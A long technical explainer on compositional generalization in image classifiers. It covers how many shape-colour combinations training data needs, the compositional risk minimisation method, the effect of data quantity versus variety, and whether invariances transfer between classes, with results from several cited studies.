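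The theory also covers more than two attributes. Mahajan and colleagues write each combination as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each value that is present. They illustrate this with Waterbirds, a set of photographs of water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds. The four places in the list stand for water bird, land bird, water and land. If water birds on land are missing from the training data, we can get them from the other three groups:

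[0, 1, 0, 1] − [0, 1, 1, 0] + [1, 0, 1, 0] = [1, 0, 0, 1]

This is a land bird on land, minus a land bird on water, plus a water bird on water. The weights (+1, −1 and +1) add up to one. The combinations we can reach with sums whose weights add up to one form the *discrete affine hull* of the training data. Mahajan and colleagues prove that a model of this form that fits the training groups perfectly is right about every group in the hull. Outside the hull, a perfect fit guarantees nothing, because scores can still shift, just as we could add 5 to "cup" and subtract it from "red".

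In the kitchenware example, we can reach all 288,000 combinations from 46. The photographer picks one starting combination and then changes one attribute at a time, which adds 9 combinations for the other classes, 11 for the other colours, and 4, 7, 9 and 5 for the remaining attributes. At 100 pictures per combination and one picture every ten seconds, this takes about 13 hours, compared with nine years for all 288,000.

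### How many random combinations are enough?

Engineers can't always choose which combinations they get. For m attributes with d values each, Mahajan and colleagues prove that the hull of s randomly drawn combinations contains the whole grid with probability above 1 − 1/c if

s ≥ 2c(md + d log d)

For six attributes with ten values each and c = 10, this is 20 × (60 + 23), or about 1,660 of the million possible combinations, for a probability above 90%. The theorem requires d to be "sufficiently large" but gives no threshold. A slightly different bound in the appendix, 2cd(m + 1 + ln d), has no such condition and gives about 1,860 combinations.

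After the first draw, new combinations have to enlarge the hull m(d − 1) times. As long as the hull covers less than half of the grid, each draw has at least an even chance of landing outside it, so each enlargement takes at most two draws on average. Later enlargements take longer because less of the grid is left outside the hull, which is why the bound includes the term d log d. In our example, the average number of draws is at most about 186. The bound of 1,860 is ten times higher to provide the 90% guarantee, so engineers probably need far fewer draws than that. If they can choose the combinations, 55 are enough.

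The theorem assumes that every combination is equally likely to be drawn, which is unrealistic for photographs from the web. But a combination's rarity matters less in this theory than it would if every combination needed its own pictures. For example, "tiny seat", which Uselis and colleagues gave as an example of a gap in LAION-400M, could be computed from common pairs as long as those pairs connect "tiny" and "seat".

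### Two combinations per value

Uselis and colleagues prove a similar result about a network's features, the numbers it uses to encode a picture. They assume that the features are the sum of one vector for the shape and one for the colour. Two combinations for each shape and each colour are then enough to build a linear classifier that gets every other combination right. With ten shapes and ten colours, that is 20 of the 100 combinations.

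Their proof uses a particular arrangement. The first shape appears in the first and second colours, the second shape in the second and third, and so on, until the last shape appears in the last colour and the first. In the graph, the lines form a ring through all 20 points. (One of the 20 cells is redundant, since a ring with one line removed is still connected.)

Which combinations we have matters as much as how many. Suppose cups and plates come only in red and green, while bowls and jugs come only in blue and yellow. Each object and each colour then occurs in two combinations, but the graph linking objects to their colours has two separate halves, so we can't compute what a blue cup looks like.

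The proposition also requires the vectors for shapes and colours to be independent, so that the classifier can distinguish a change of colour from a change of shape. Uselis and colleagues point out that independence can become impossible when there are many shapes and colours, because a network has a limited number of features.

Additive features make new combinations easy, and Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that under certain conditions they are also necessary. They consider k attributes with two values each and a linear classifier trained on the network's features. The classifier must name every attribute correctly in all 2ᵏ combinations, and it must give the same probabilities whichever of several permitted training sets it learned from. It can do both only if the features are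 additive and a change in one attribute moves them at right angles to a change in another.

The proof works for two kinds of training set. The first is a starting combination plus, for each attribute, one combination that differs from it only in that attribute. With ten two-valued attributes, that is 11 of the 1,024 combinations. The second is any set with one combination more than half the grid. The extra combination is needed because, if red and blue are the only colours, the red objects alone fill half the grid, and a training set of only those would contain nothing blue.

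The requirement of identical probabilities is very strict, and the paper calls it an idealisation. A network that only has to recognise blue cups after training on one particular set could do so without additive features. In practice, the features of large pretrained networks are only partly additive.

### A classifier built from separate parts

The method that Mahajan and colleagues propose is called compositional risk minimisation (CRM). It has four steps:

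1. A network turns each picture into features, and a final linear layer computes one energy for each value of each attribute. For 10 classes and 12 colours, that is 22 numbers instead of 120.
2. In training, the program adds up the energies for each combination and learns to name the class and the colour together. The score of a combination also includes its frequency in the training data and an adjustable offset B.
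3. After training, the program computes a new offset B* for every combination, including the missing ones, and replaces the training frequencies with equal ones.
4. For a new picture, the classifier computes the probability of every combination. The probability of "cup" is the sum over cups of all colours.

Mahajan and colleagues illustrate the effect with four clouds of points, centred on the corners of a square. The corners can stand for red cups, red plates, blue plates and blue cups, with blue cups left out of training. A classifier that has only the other three combinations as classes splits the blue cups' corner diagonally between "red cup" and "blue plate", so it mistakes about half of the blue cups for plates. CRM adds a fourth region for blue cups in the right place.

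The third step is necessary because the constant Z(z) is not a sum of parts, so its value for a missing combination doesn't follow from the energies by simple addition. But the program can estimate it from the training pictures:

B*(z) = log meanₓ [ exp(−E(x, z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(−E(x, z′) − B(z′)) ]

E(x, z) is the total energy of combination z, and the sum runs over the combinations z′ that occur in training. The denominator estimates how common a picture like x is in the training data. The average uses training pictures, which are not evenly spread over all possible pictures, and dividing by the denominator corrects for this. The correction has a large effect. On Waterbirds, CRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% with the old offsets to 78.7% with the new ones.

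The guarantee for CRM also assumes that the classifier has learned the right probabilities for every possible picture. This is hard to satisfy for combinations missing from the training data, such as a blue cup. To score a blue cup, the method relies on how much better the picture fits "red cup" than "red plate". Both fit very badly because the object is blue, so the method is comparing two tiny probabilities. The network learns the right ratio between them for red objects, but blue plates show it little more than that both should be tiny. Whether the ratio is right for a blue cup therefore depends on how the network generalises from red objects to blue ones, which was the original problem. The linear layer limits how the energies can vary, and all the networks in the experiments had been pretrained on other data, which may help.

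### Tests with one group removed

Standard benchmarks for spurious correlations contain at least a few pictures of every group (combination of class and nuisance attribute), so Mahajan and colleagues removed one group at a time from the training and validation data, retrained each method and averaged the results. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the nuisance attribute, and MetaShift, which has pictures of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

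| Data set | ERM | Group DRO | Logit adjustment | CRM | Group DRO with no group missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0 | 42.3 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| CelebA | 39.0 | 67.8 | 57.4 | 81.8 | 91.0 |
| MetaShift | 60.5 | 63.8 | 63.0 | 73.4 | 80.7 |

Group DRO works by reweighting groups, so it can't give more weight to a group that has no pictures. When no group was missing from Waterbirds, it did slightly better than CRM (87.3% against 86.0%). With one group missing, it did no better than ordinary training. In the worst case, with no pictures of land birds on water, its worst-group accuracy was 11.7%, while CRM's was 73.0%.

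The comparison is closer with logit adjustment, which corrects each class's score for how often the class occurs with a given background. Logit adjustment almost matched CRM on Waterbirds, so the additive structure may have added little there, but CRM was 24 points better on CelebA.

CRM's advantage was also large with more attributes. In another CelebA test, Mahajan and colleagues added glasses, hats and earrings as nuisance attributes, making 32 groups, and again removed one group at a time. CRM reached a worst-group accuracy of 63.2%, compared with 34.3% for the next best method and 11.2% for group DRO. CRM had separate energies for each attribute, whereas the other methods treated the four nuisance attributes as a single attribute with 16 values. The theory predicts the largest benefit in this kind of situation.

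CRM did less well on NICO++, which has 60 classes in six kinds of setting. The training data lacked 23 of the 360 groups. CRM's worst-group accuracy was 40.3%, against 35.3% for ERM, but with a standard error of 4.3 points the difference could be chance. Average accuracy was about 85% for both methods. The missing groups are probably not the main reason for CRM's low worst-group accuracy, since so few are missing that the graph is still connected. With fewer than 50 test pictures per group on average, the worst of 360 groups is also likely to score low partly by chance.

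None of these experiments tests the theory's claim that a tiny share of the combinations is enough. The training data included at least 90% of the groups in NICO++ and in the CelebA test with 32 groups, and three quarters in the tests with four groups. Mahajan and colleagues removed a far larger share in a test on artificial data. With two attributes of 10 to 50 values each, CRM predicted the first attribute correctly about 90% of the time after training on 20% of the combinations. With seven to nine attributes of two values each, training on 10% of the combinations kept accuracy within 10 percentage points of that achieved with all of them. But they generated these data from an additive energy distribution, so the theory's central assumption was true by design. In addition, none of the image benchmarks used object colour as the nuisance attribute.

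### Labels and interactions

CRM needs a label for every attribute of every training picture, which Mahajan and colleagues call a key limitation. Someone has to record, for example, that a cup is red, stands on a wooden table and is lit from the left. If nobody records the lighting, and all the blue plates happen to be in dim light, the energy for "blue" will partly measure dimness, and a blue cup in bright light may be scored as a poor match for "blue".

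Other methods first guess the nuisance attributes from a network's behaviour, but Mahajan and colleagues say that researchers have yet to extend these methods to missing combinations. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) addresses the case where some groups are missing and no picture has a group label. It instead uses a broader label for the object, such as "bird" for "water bird".

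Even with perfect labels, the energy of a real picture may not be the sum of separate energies for its attributes. The assumption seems reasonable for painted cups and plates, because paint looks much the same on both. But what people call red hair is closer to orange. If the energy for "red" is low for orange hair, it will also be low for an orange cup, and the model will mistake the cup for a red one. Separate energies for "red", "hair" and "cup" cannot fully capture the different meaning of "red" for hair.

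Engineers can handle such an interaction by treating two attributes as one. For example, blue glass and blue china look different because the background shows through the glass. If colour and material in the kitchenware example become a single attribute with 60 values, the photographer needs 90 cells instead of 46. If the class also interacts with both, the number rises to 621. That is still far below 288,000, but someone has to know which attributes interact before choosing what to photograph.

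## Does more data help, or only more varied data?

Engineers without the attribute labels that compositional risk minimisation requires can still collect more pictures for an ordinary network. They can add more of the same, such as another thousand red cups, or add combinations missing from the training set, such as a few green cups. People who disagree about whether more data helps often mean different things by "more data". One side expects a larger dataset to fix the failure on new combinations, while the other holds that extra pictures of the same combinations add nothing.

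Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) argue in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that scale helps. They trained plain feedforward networks on artificial tasks. Each task is a small network, built by adding up a few weight matrices from a fixed stock. The trained network receives input numbers and a code for the matrices used, and has to reproduce the small network's output. With a stock of 16 matrices and up to three per task, the trained networks performed almost perfectly on combinations that were not in the training data. Larger networks did better, and the number of training combinations they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible combinations.

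In these experiments, more data meant more distinct combinations. Redhardt and colleagues drew fresh examples throughout training, so no training combination was short of examples. Their networks also failed when some matrices occurred only with each other. The same obstacle arises when a graph of shapes and colours splits into disconnected parts. They conclude that not every kind of scaling works, which is closer to the opposing view than their title suggests.

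### Image classifiers trained on part of a grid

Uselis and colleagues tested the opposing view with image classifiers. They trained a ResNet-50 from random starting weights to name two attributes, each with n possible values. Each value appeared in k combinations, so the training set contained n × k of the n² possible combinations. These followed the same staggered pattern as in their proof. The data sets included coloured digits, abstract coloured shapes, rendered objects of different sizes and hues, and animals in front of various backgrounds.

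The researchers chose the best moment in each training run by checking accuracy on the unseen combinations, which gave the networks an advantage they wouldn't have in practice. Even so, with three values per attribute and two combinations per value, the networks were almost always right on the combinations they had trained on and much worse on the others. Accuracy at naming digits fell by about 78 percentage points. In each data set, accuracy fell much less for one attribute, such as the hue of the rendered objects, where it fell by only 17 points.

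To test whether more pictures would help, they trained on 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 pictures of the coloured digits and the rendered objects, and on up to 120,000 from two other data sets. With four times as many pictures, accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60 to 80 percentage points below accuracy on the training combinations.

However, this test used k = 1, which makes the training set colour-coded: the digit and colour labels always change together. A network that applies one rule to both labels can get at most one of them right on a new combination, so its average accuracy can't exceed 50%. No amount of such data could separate colour from shape, so the result is little evidence of how extra pictures affect accuracy when the data contain some information that distinguishes the two.

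In a smaller experiment on MPI3D, a collection of photographs of real objects, Uselis and colleagues used three values of each attribute and showed each value in two combinations, so training covered six of the nine possible combinations. Colour alone no longer determined shape, yet adding more pictures of the same six combinations brought no improvement, while adding more values or combinations did. In another comparison, a vision transformer trained on 13 of the 14 possible combinations per value scored 66.0% on the unseen combinations with 60,000 pictures and 57.3% with 120,000.

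One possible explanation is that the networks use colour to rule out shapes. Suppose that cups are red or green, plates are green or blue, and bowls are blue or red. A network can then learn that blue objects are never cups and use shape only to tell blue plates from blue bowls. This rule fails on every blue cup, but adding another thousand pictures of the same six combinations of shape and colour wouldn't correct it, because it is right on all of them. The experiment didn't check whether the networks had learned such a rule, but the single linear unit behaved the same way on the red-cup set, where it treated blue as evidence against "cup".

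### What changes as the grid fills up

The classifiers improved when they were trained on more combinations. On coloured digits, a ResNet-50 trained on each digit in four of the ten colours named 66.0% of the attributes correctly on unseen combinations, and one trained on eight of the ten reached 95.1%. Both training sets had 60,000 pictures, so the second had only half as many pictures of each combination.

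Uselis and colleagues also looked at the features inside the networks. They froze the features and trained a new linear classifier on pictures from all the cells, to see whether the features still contained the shape and the colour. Then they measured how nearly each picture's features equal a sum of one vector for each attribute value:

R² = 1 − Σₓ ‖f(x) − Σᵢ uᵢ(x)‖² / Σₓ ‖f(x) − f̄‖²

Here f(x) stands for the features of picture x, f̄ for their average over all pictures, and uᵢ(x) for the vector for the picture's value of attribute i. An R² of 1 means the features are perfectly additive. The results fall roughly into three phases.

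| Coverage | Features | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | A new classifier names the attributes with less than 80% accuracy | About chance |
| 25 to 75% | A new classifier is right about 100% of the time, but the features are only partly additive | 60 to 80% |
| Over 75% | Features are close to additive (R² above 0.8) | Above 90% on most data sets |

In the middle phase, the network's features for a blue cup still contain its shape, but the classifier misclassifies the cup because it was never trained on a blue one. The proof that two combinations per value are enough has limited practical value because these networks developed additive features only after training on most of the grid.

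The number of different combinations seems to matter as well as the share covered, so the percentages shouldn't be treated as fixed thresholds. When the researchers raised the number of values and kept k the same, accuracy rose even though coverage fell. Two combinations out of ten can therefore be better than two out of four.

Two studies of networks that answer questions about pictures broadly agree. In *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) took 29 pairs of values, such as "rubber cylinder", and removed one pair at a time from rendered scenes of coloured blocks and from the questions about them. More training data generally raised accuracy on the missing pair, but it also raised accuracy on familiar pairs, and the gap between the two settled at 5 to 6 points.

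The gap was smaller when two attributes could be combined in more ways. For the six pairs made by two materials and three shapes, it settled somewhere between 7 and 14 points. For attributes that make 16 or more pairs, it was close to zero. Colour has more values than material, so the difference could have come from colour itself rather than the number of pairs. To check this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues trained on 4, 8, 16 or 24 combinations of colour and shape, and the gap was again larger with fewer combinations.

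In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) kept the number of training pictures at 40,000 and roughly halved the variety of objects twice. In one simulated world, where objects differed in shape, size and material, one system's accuracy on questions about scenes of unseen objects fell from 85.4% to 70.3% and then to 55.4%. Accuracy also fell when they gave the question-answering network an exact list of each object's properties instead of a picture. So variety still mattered when the input already separated the properties, because the network had to learn to treat them separately.

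### Drawing a shape in a new colour

The most direct comparison of data variety and data quantity for colour and shape comes from image generators. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step. Each model was given a shape and a colour and had to draw one matching object. A program measured both attributes and counted the picture as correct only if both matched.

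These models are generators, which receive shape and colour as separate inputs and only have to combine them. A classifier has to work out the shape and may use colour as a shortcut, so these results are indirect evidence about whether a classifier would recognise a blue cup.

Sethi and colleagues used four shapes and eight colours, which make 32 combinations. They trained models on 25%, 50% or 75% of the combinations, with 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 pictures in total. For a fixed number of pictures, training on more combinations raised accuracy on the unseen ones. This held at 15,000 pictures, even though going from 25% to 75% of the combinations cut the number of pictures of each from 1,875 to 625. Adding pictures without adding combinations brought no consistent gain.

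They then varied the size of the grid, with about 15,000 pictures each time. Accuracy on unseen combinations was near 40% when each shape came in two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more. Where accuracy was low, it varied a lot between random seeds. In the smallest grid, with two colours per shape, the mean and standard deviation were both 38.4%.

In theory, two combinations are enough for each value, whether it is a shape or a colour. These models seem to need up to three times as many, but Sethi and colleagues counted only the colours per shape. In the grid of four shapes and eight colours, two colours per shape makes eight training cells. Every colour had to appear at least once, so each appeared exactly once, with a single shape. Connecting all 12 shapes and colours takes at least 11 cells, so the theory's guarantee doesn't apply here.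 Comparing the number of training cells with the minimum needed to connect every shape and colour is more informative.

| Shapes and colours | Colours per shape | Training cells | Fewest cells that can connect all values | Accuracy on unseen combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 2 | 8 | 11 | 38.4 |
| 8 and 8 | 2 | 16 | 15 | 42.0 |
| 4 and 16 | 4 | 16 | 19 | 59.1 |
| 4 and 8 | 4 | 16 | 11 | 89.6 |
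| 8 and 16 | 4 | 32 | 23 | 100 |
| 8 and 8 | 4 | 32 | 15 | 100 |
| 4 and 8 | 6 | 24 | 11 | 100 |

The five remaining settings had even more cells to spare than the fifth row, and all reached 100%. In the first and third rows, the training cells can't connect all the values. In the second they can, but only if they are well chosen, and these were drawn at random. Every setting with at least one and a half times the minimum was perfect. Measured this way, practice is much closer to theory than "six instead of two" suggests, at least for simple pictures of a single object. (Some of the settings had only one training run, so the exact ratio shouldn't carry much weight.)

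Other pairs of attributes needed different amounts of coverage. Models that combined colour with position got each attribute right at least 97% of the time at 25% coverage. Models that combined shape with position drew the right shape in 12.9% of unseen combinations at 25% coverage and in all of them at 75%. Models that combined shape with number of objects drew the right shape only 10% of the time at 75% coverage, largely because the objects touched and merged.

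More data did not help with unseen values either. Sethi and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures and asked for sizes, positions, angles and numbers of objects outside the training range. Accuracy didn't improve by more than the variation between random seeds. They could not run this test on colour because each colour was a separate label, and a model learns nothing about a label that is missing from its training data.

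### Choosing a rule as a matter of compression

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why extra pictures help in some cases and not in others, by treating learning as compression. Suppose two people have the same N pictures, and one wants to send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. She can send a rule, followed by the information needed to correct its predictions. A more complicated rule takes more bits to send but may need fewer corrections.

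The idealised learner picks the rule p with the smallest total:

min over p of [ L(p) + N · Eₓ D(p*ₓ ‖ pₓ) ]

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here gives the extra bits needed per label when using the rule's probabilities pₓ instead of the true ones, p*ₓ. Eₓ averages D over pictures like those in the training data, and the second part of the formula is N times this average. L(p) is counted only once, but the second part grows with every picture.

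If shape is the more complicated rule and also the more accurate one, the learner switches from colour to shape at

N = (L_shape − L_colour) / (D_colour − D_shape)

Suppose there are two classes, shape always predicts the label correctly, and the shape rule takes an invented figure of 2,000 bits more to describe than the colour rule. If colour agrees with the label 75% of the time, encoding each label takes 0.81 bits under the colour rule, and the switch to the shape rule happens at about 2,500 pictures. It happens at about 7,000 pictures if colour agrees 95% of the time, and at about 25,000 if colour agrees 99% of the time. If colour always agrees, as in the colour-coded set, the colour rule needs no extra bits for any label, so the switch never happens.

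In the original Colored MNIST, more data makes the classifier's reliance on colour worse. Colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%, so encoding a label takes 0.61 bits with the colour rule and 0.81 with the shape rule. The colour rule is also shorter to describe, and each extra picture increases its advantage by 0.2 bits. More data stops the classifier relying on colour only when shape predicts the label better than colour does.

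To measure the model cost of a real network, Marty and colleagues used a method called prequential coding. They trained networks on larger and larger parts of a data set and tested each one on the pictures that came next. The model cost is approximately the sum of the extra losses along the way:

L(p) ≈ Σᵢ [ loss on picture i after training on the earlier pictures − loss on picture i after training on all of them ]

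A cue can also be called easy if a network can learn it from few pictures. This is a third definition, alongside those based on network size and eigenvalues. To measure how many pictures each cue requires, the researchers shuffled the other cues so that only that one could predict the label.

### When more data helps and when it hurts

Marty and colleagues tested the account on their own version of Colored MNIST, training a small feedforward network to tell digits below 5 from the rest. In one experiment, the digit always gave the right label, and colour matched that label in 75% of the pictures. Networks trained on few pictures relied on colour. As the training set grew, they switched to the digit, at about the size the formula predicted. When the researchers made colour less reliable, the switch happened with fewer pictures.

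In a second experiment, more data eventually did harm. The pictures came from two equally common environments with opposite colour codes. Red meant a high digit in one and a low digit in the other, so colour alone could not predict the label. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so that classifying by the digit itself could be at most 85% accurate, and coloured the digits to match the resulting labels. They also put a pattern of black and white pixels along the right edge of each picture, using a separate set of 50 patterns for each environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could tell which colour code applied and then read the label off the colour without errors.

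With a moderate number of pictures, the networks relied on the digit. With many pictures, they switched to the patterns, because the better predictions made up for the added complexity of memorising the patterns. More patterns delayed this switch. A limited data set had kept the networks from relying on a complex cue that would fail as soon as the patterns changed. Something similar could happen with photographs from two online shops, if one mostly sold red cups and the other blue ones. A network with enough data might learn to recognise each shop's camera or lighting, and then use colour after all.

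Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This is strong support, though the prediction relies on measuring how fast the same kind of network learns each cue alone. It explains which cue a network uses, but not why one is easier to learn. The networks and pictures were also very simple, because measuring the model cost means training many networks from scratch. Real networks switched gradually, so near the switching point they probably used some of both cues.

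### An experiment that could decide

The formula can reconcile most of these results. More pictures of the same cells increase N but don't change each rule's excess data cost. Pictures from new cells can change it, because they may include objects that the colour rule labels wrongly. In the main test by Uselis and colleagues, colour predicted every label perfectly, so the colour rule's excess data cost was zero, and multiplying it by a larger N made no difference. The same would be true on MPI3D if the networks used colour to rule out shapes. In the first experiment by Marty and colleagues, the colour rule was wrong for a quarter of the pictures, and more data helped.

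However, that experiment included every combination of digit class and colour. It shows that more data can make a network use shape when some combinations are rare, but not that the same would happen when some are missing altogether. The formula doesn't guarantee this either, because it counts errors only on pictures like those in the training data. If the training data contains no blue cups, getting every blue cup wrong adds nothing to a rule's error count.

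A better test would train classifiers from scratch on ten shapes in ten colours. Each shape would have its usual colour in 90% of its pictures and one of four other colours in the remaining 10%, and would never appear in the last five. The shape-colour pairs in the training data would have to connect all the shapes and colours, directly or through other pairs. Researchers would vary the number of pictures, from about a thousand to a million, separately from the number of colours each shape appears in. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, a 2026 study of image generators, varies the size of the data set and the number of missing pairs independently, so the design is practical.

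If accuracy on the missing colours jumped near the predicted switching point, more pictures of the same shape-colour combinations would fix the problem whenever the data contain some exceptions to the colour rule. If accuracy rose on the four rare colours but stayed low on the five missing ones, the networks would have learned to use shape while still using colour to rule shapes out, and only new combinations would help.

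## Does tolerance to colour carry over from one class to another?

A training set that shows plates in all 12 colours and every other object only in red contains enough information, in principle, to work out what a blue cup looks like, but an ordinary network may not use it. If the network applies what it learns about colour from plates to other objects, each new class needs pictures in only one colour rather than in all 12.

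With C classes and K colours, the data must cover C + K − 1 combinations of class and colour if tolerance carries over between classes, and all C × K if it doesn't. For a catalogue of 1,000 classes in 12 colours, that is 1,011 combinations if tolerance carries over and 12,000 if it doesn't. At 100 pictures per combination and one picture every ten seconds, a photographer shooting continuously would need about 12 days for the 1,011 combinations and four and a half months for the 12,000.

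### Characters with many examples and characters with five

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues ran the most direct controlled test of this in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022). They used Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of 49 classes of handwritten Japanese characters, and removed pictures until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5. Class sizes fell with the square of a class's rank, so we calculate that only six classes had more than 100 pictures and about 20 had just five.

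They made three versions of this data set. In one they rotated every picture by a random angle, in another they replaced the black background with a random shade of grey, and in the third they thickened or thinned the strokes. They changed each picture only once, not repeatedly as in augmentation, so a class with five pictures had only five backgrounds. The backgrounds were random in every class, so they had no systematic link with the label, unlike the colours in Colored MNIST.

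To measure invariance, Zhou and colleagues compared the network's predictions before and after a new random change:

eKLD = E[ D( P(·|x) ‖ P(·|x′) ) ]

Here x is a test picture, x′ is the same picture after the change, P gives the probabilities the network assigns to the classes, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The divergence is zero if the change doesn't affect the probabilities. With two classes, a drop from 90% to 50% confidence in the first class gives 0.37, and a drop from 90% to 10% gives 1.76.

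For all three kinds of change, the networks were less invariant on smaller classes. Balanced resampling, which shows the network small and large classes equally often in the later part of training, generally improved invariance but didn't remove the trend. It repeats the same five backgrounds more often without adding new ones. A simpler convolutional network gave similar results.

Small classes also had fewer different characters to learn from, which could have caused the trend. Zhou and colleagues therefore built data sets in which every class started from the same number of original pictures, five, and larger classes differed only in having more altered copies of them. The trend remained, so they attribute it largely to the variety of changes the network saw in each class. However, the larger classes still had more pictures in total, and only the resampled training corrected for this,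 though not fully.

These results rule out complete transfer, but not partial transfer. The small classes may have gained something from the large ones, and measuring how much would require comparing these networks with ones trained without the large classes. The test also varied only the brightness of a grey background, not the hue of an object.

### Learning the change itself

The remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose is called generative invariance transfer (GIT). It separates learning how pictures vary from learning the classes:

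1. A generative network trains on pictures from all classes, without their labels, and learns to produce altered versions of a picture it receives.
2. During classifier training, the program passes some of the pictures from small classes through this generator and keeps their labels.
3. The classifier trains on a mixture of altered and unaltered pictures.

The generator can change a character's background without identifying the character, so it can apply what it learned from a class with thousands of pictures to a class with five. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with each class weighted equally. All the classifiers used balanced resampling and either the standard loss or LDAM, a loss designed for classes of unequal size.

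| Data set | Standard loss | With GIT | LDAM | With GIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, varied background | 42.2 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 58.9 |
| Characters, varied strokes | 39.5 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| German traffic signs | 64.5 | 75.2 | 77.3 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.0 | 42.7 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 17.0 | 17.4 | 20.5 | 22.0 |

GIT also made the networks' invariance more even between large and small classes. The generator and the classifier were trained on the same pictures, so the data already contained the information needed for transfer, but ordinary training did not use it.

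Some of GIT's gain came from something other than the intended change. On the characters with varied backgrounds, GIT did better than unlimited augmentation with the true background change, which reached 44.2% with the standard loss. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the generator had also learned natural variation in the characters. On the two CIFAR datasets, with the standard loss, a standard package of hand-made augmentations did better than GIT, but with LDAM it did slightly worse.

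The generator's pictures were also poorer than the originals, which lowered accuracy on large classes. With the standard loss, applying GIT to all the traffic sign classes instead of only the rarest reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 66.2%. GIT did not improve accuracy on iNaturalist, a set of 8,142 species, possibly because the generator did not preserve the differences between species well enough. On the traffic signs, the generator learned to vary the colour of the object as well as the lighting and background. A cup classifier needs this colour variation, but it is risky for any class that depends on colour.

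### Why similar pictures matter more than shared rules

Zhou and colleagues left open why classifiers transfer so poorly. Perin and Deny (2024) offer an explanation in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*. They trained networks on handwritten digits in eight rotations but omitted the upright pictures of one digit. All the other digits appeared in every rotation, so a network could have learned that rotation doesn't matter. Yet a feedforward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did much worse on the omitted upright pictures than on other new pictures. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help, but training on more closely spaced angles did.

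The explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one picture affects the network's output for another. According to this theory, a network recognises pictures left out of training if they are close enough to training pictures of the same class and the classes are distinct enough. Having other classes that rotate in the same way doesn't help by itself.

We can apply a simplified version of this to pure colours on a black background. To compare two pictures, we multiply their pixel values, add up the products and scale the result so that identical pictures score 1. A blue cup and a red cup score 0 because they are bright in different channels. A blue cup and a blue plate might score 0.7 (an invented figure) because their silhouettes overlap, so the blue cup is closer to the plate than to the red cup. Adding a magenta cup to the training set hardly helps,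 because magenta is 60° from blue on the colour circle and the two cups score only 0.71. A cup 30° from blue scores 0.89, well above the plate. A network trained on cups in 11 of 12 evenly spaced hues could therefore recognise a cup in the last hue, while a network trained only on red cups could not.

The theory strictly applies only to extremely wide networks whose kernel stays fixed during training, though it matched Perin and Deny's ordinary networks well. A network that learns new features could find that cups are similar in ways their pixels don't show.

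### Evidence for some transfer

Several earlier experiments found that experience with some objects helps with others. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained networks from random starting weights to name both an object and the direction it was viewed from. The pictures included toy vehicles on a turntable and computer-drawn cars in street scenes. Madan and colleagues held back some combinations of object and direction and trained on a growing number of the others, keeping the total number of pictures the same. Accuracy on the held-back combinations rose substantially as the number of training combinations grew, even though each training combination had fewer pictures.

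Madan and colleagues found that two separate networks, one for the object and one for the viewpoint, did much better on unseen combinations than a single network with shared layers. Doubling the width of the shared network made little difference. Their explanation is that a shared network has to preserve information about both attributes, while a separate network can discard information about the other attribute. They found more units that responded strongly to one object from every viewpoint in the separate networks, and also in networks trained on more combinations. A classifier that only has to distinguish cups from plates resembles the separate design. The classifiers of Uselis and colleagues had to predict both attributes, so their failures may overstate the difficulty for an ordinary object classifier.

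Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, tested a case closer to the example with the plates. They showed networks 10 to 40 of 50 objects, such as individual aeroplane models, from every direction and the rest from only a narrow range. The more objects the networks saw from every direction, the better they recognised the others in new orientations, even when the fully seen objects were aeroplanes and the others were abstract block shapes. The improvement was mainly for views that looked like a familiar picture rotated in its own plane. Accuracy on orientations outside the predictable groups stayed at or below chance, and pretraining on ImageNet didn't meaningfully change the pattern.

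Cooper and colleagues speculate that rotations out of the image plane are harder than rotations within it because parts of the object disappear from view. Changing an object's colour doesn't hide any of it, so tolerance to colour might carry over at least as easily as tolerance to rotation in the plane, but their experiments didn't vary colour.

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, tested networks on objects from new classes. They had trained the networks on ten classes of grey three-dimensional models, varying one property at a time, such as size, brightness or contrast. A network trained to judge whether two pictures showed the same object was right more than 90% of the time on new classes for every property except viewpoint. In networks trained to name classes, the internal features of new objects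 also became strongly invariant, even after training on only 50 objects.

However, tolerance to one property may not bring tolerance to another. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) found that networks became invariant mainly to the kinds of change they had trained on. So even if colour tolerance carries over between classes, the training data must also vary lighting, background and every other attribute in at least some classes.

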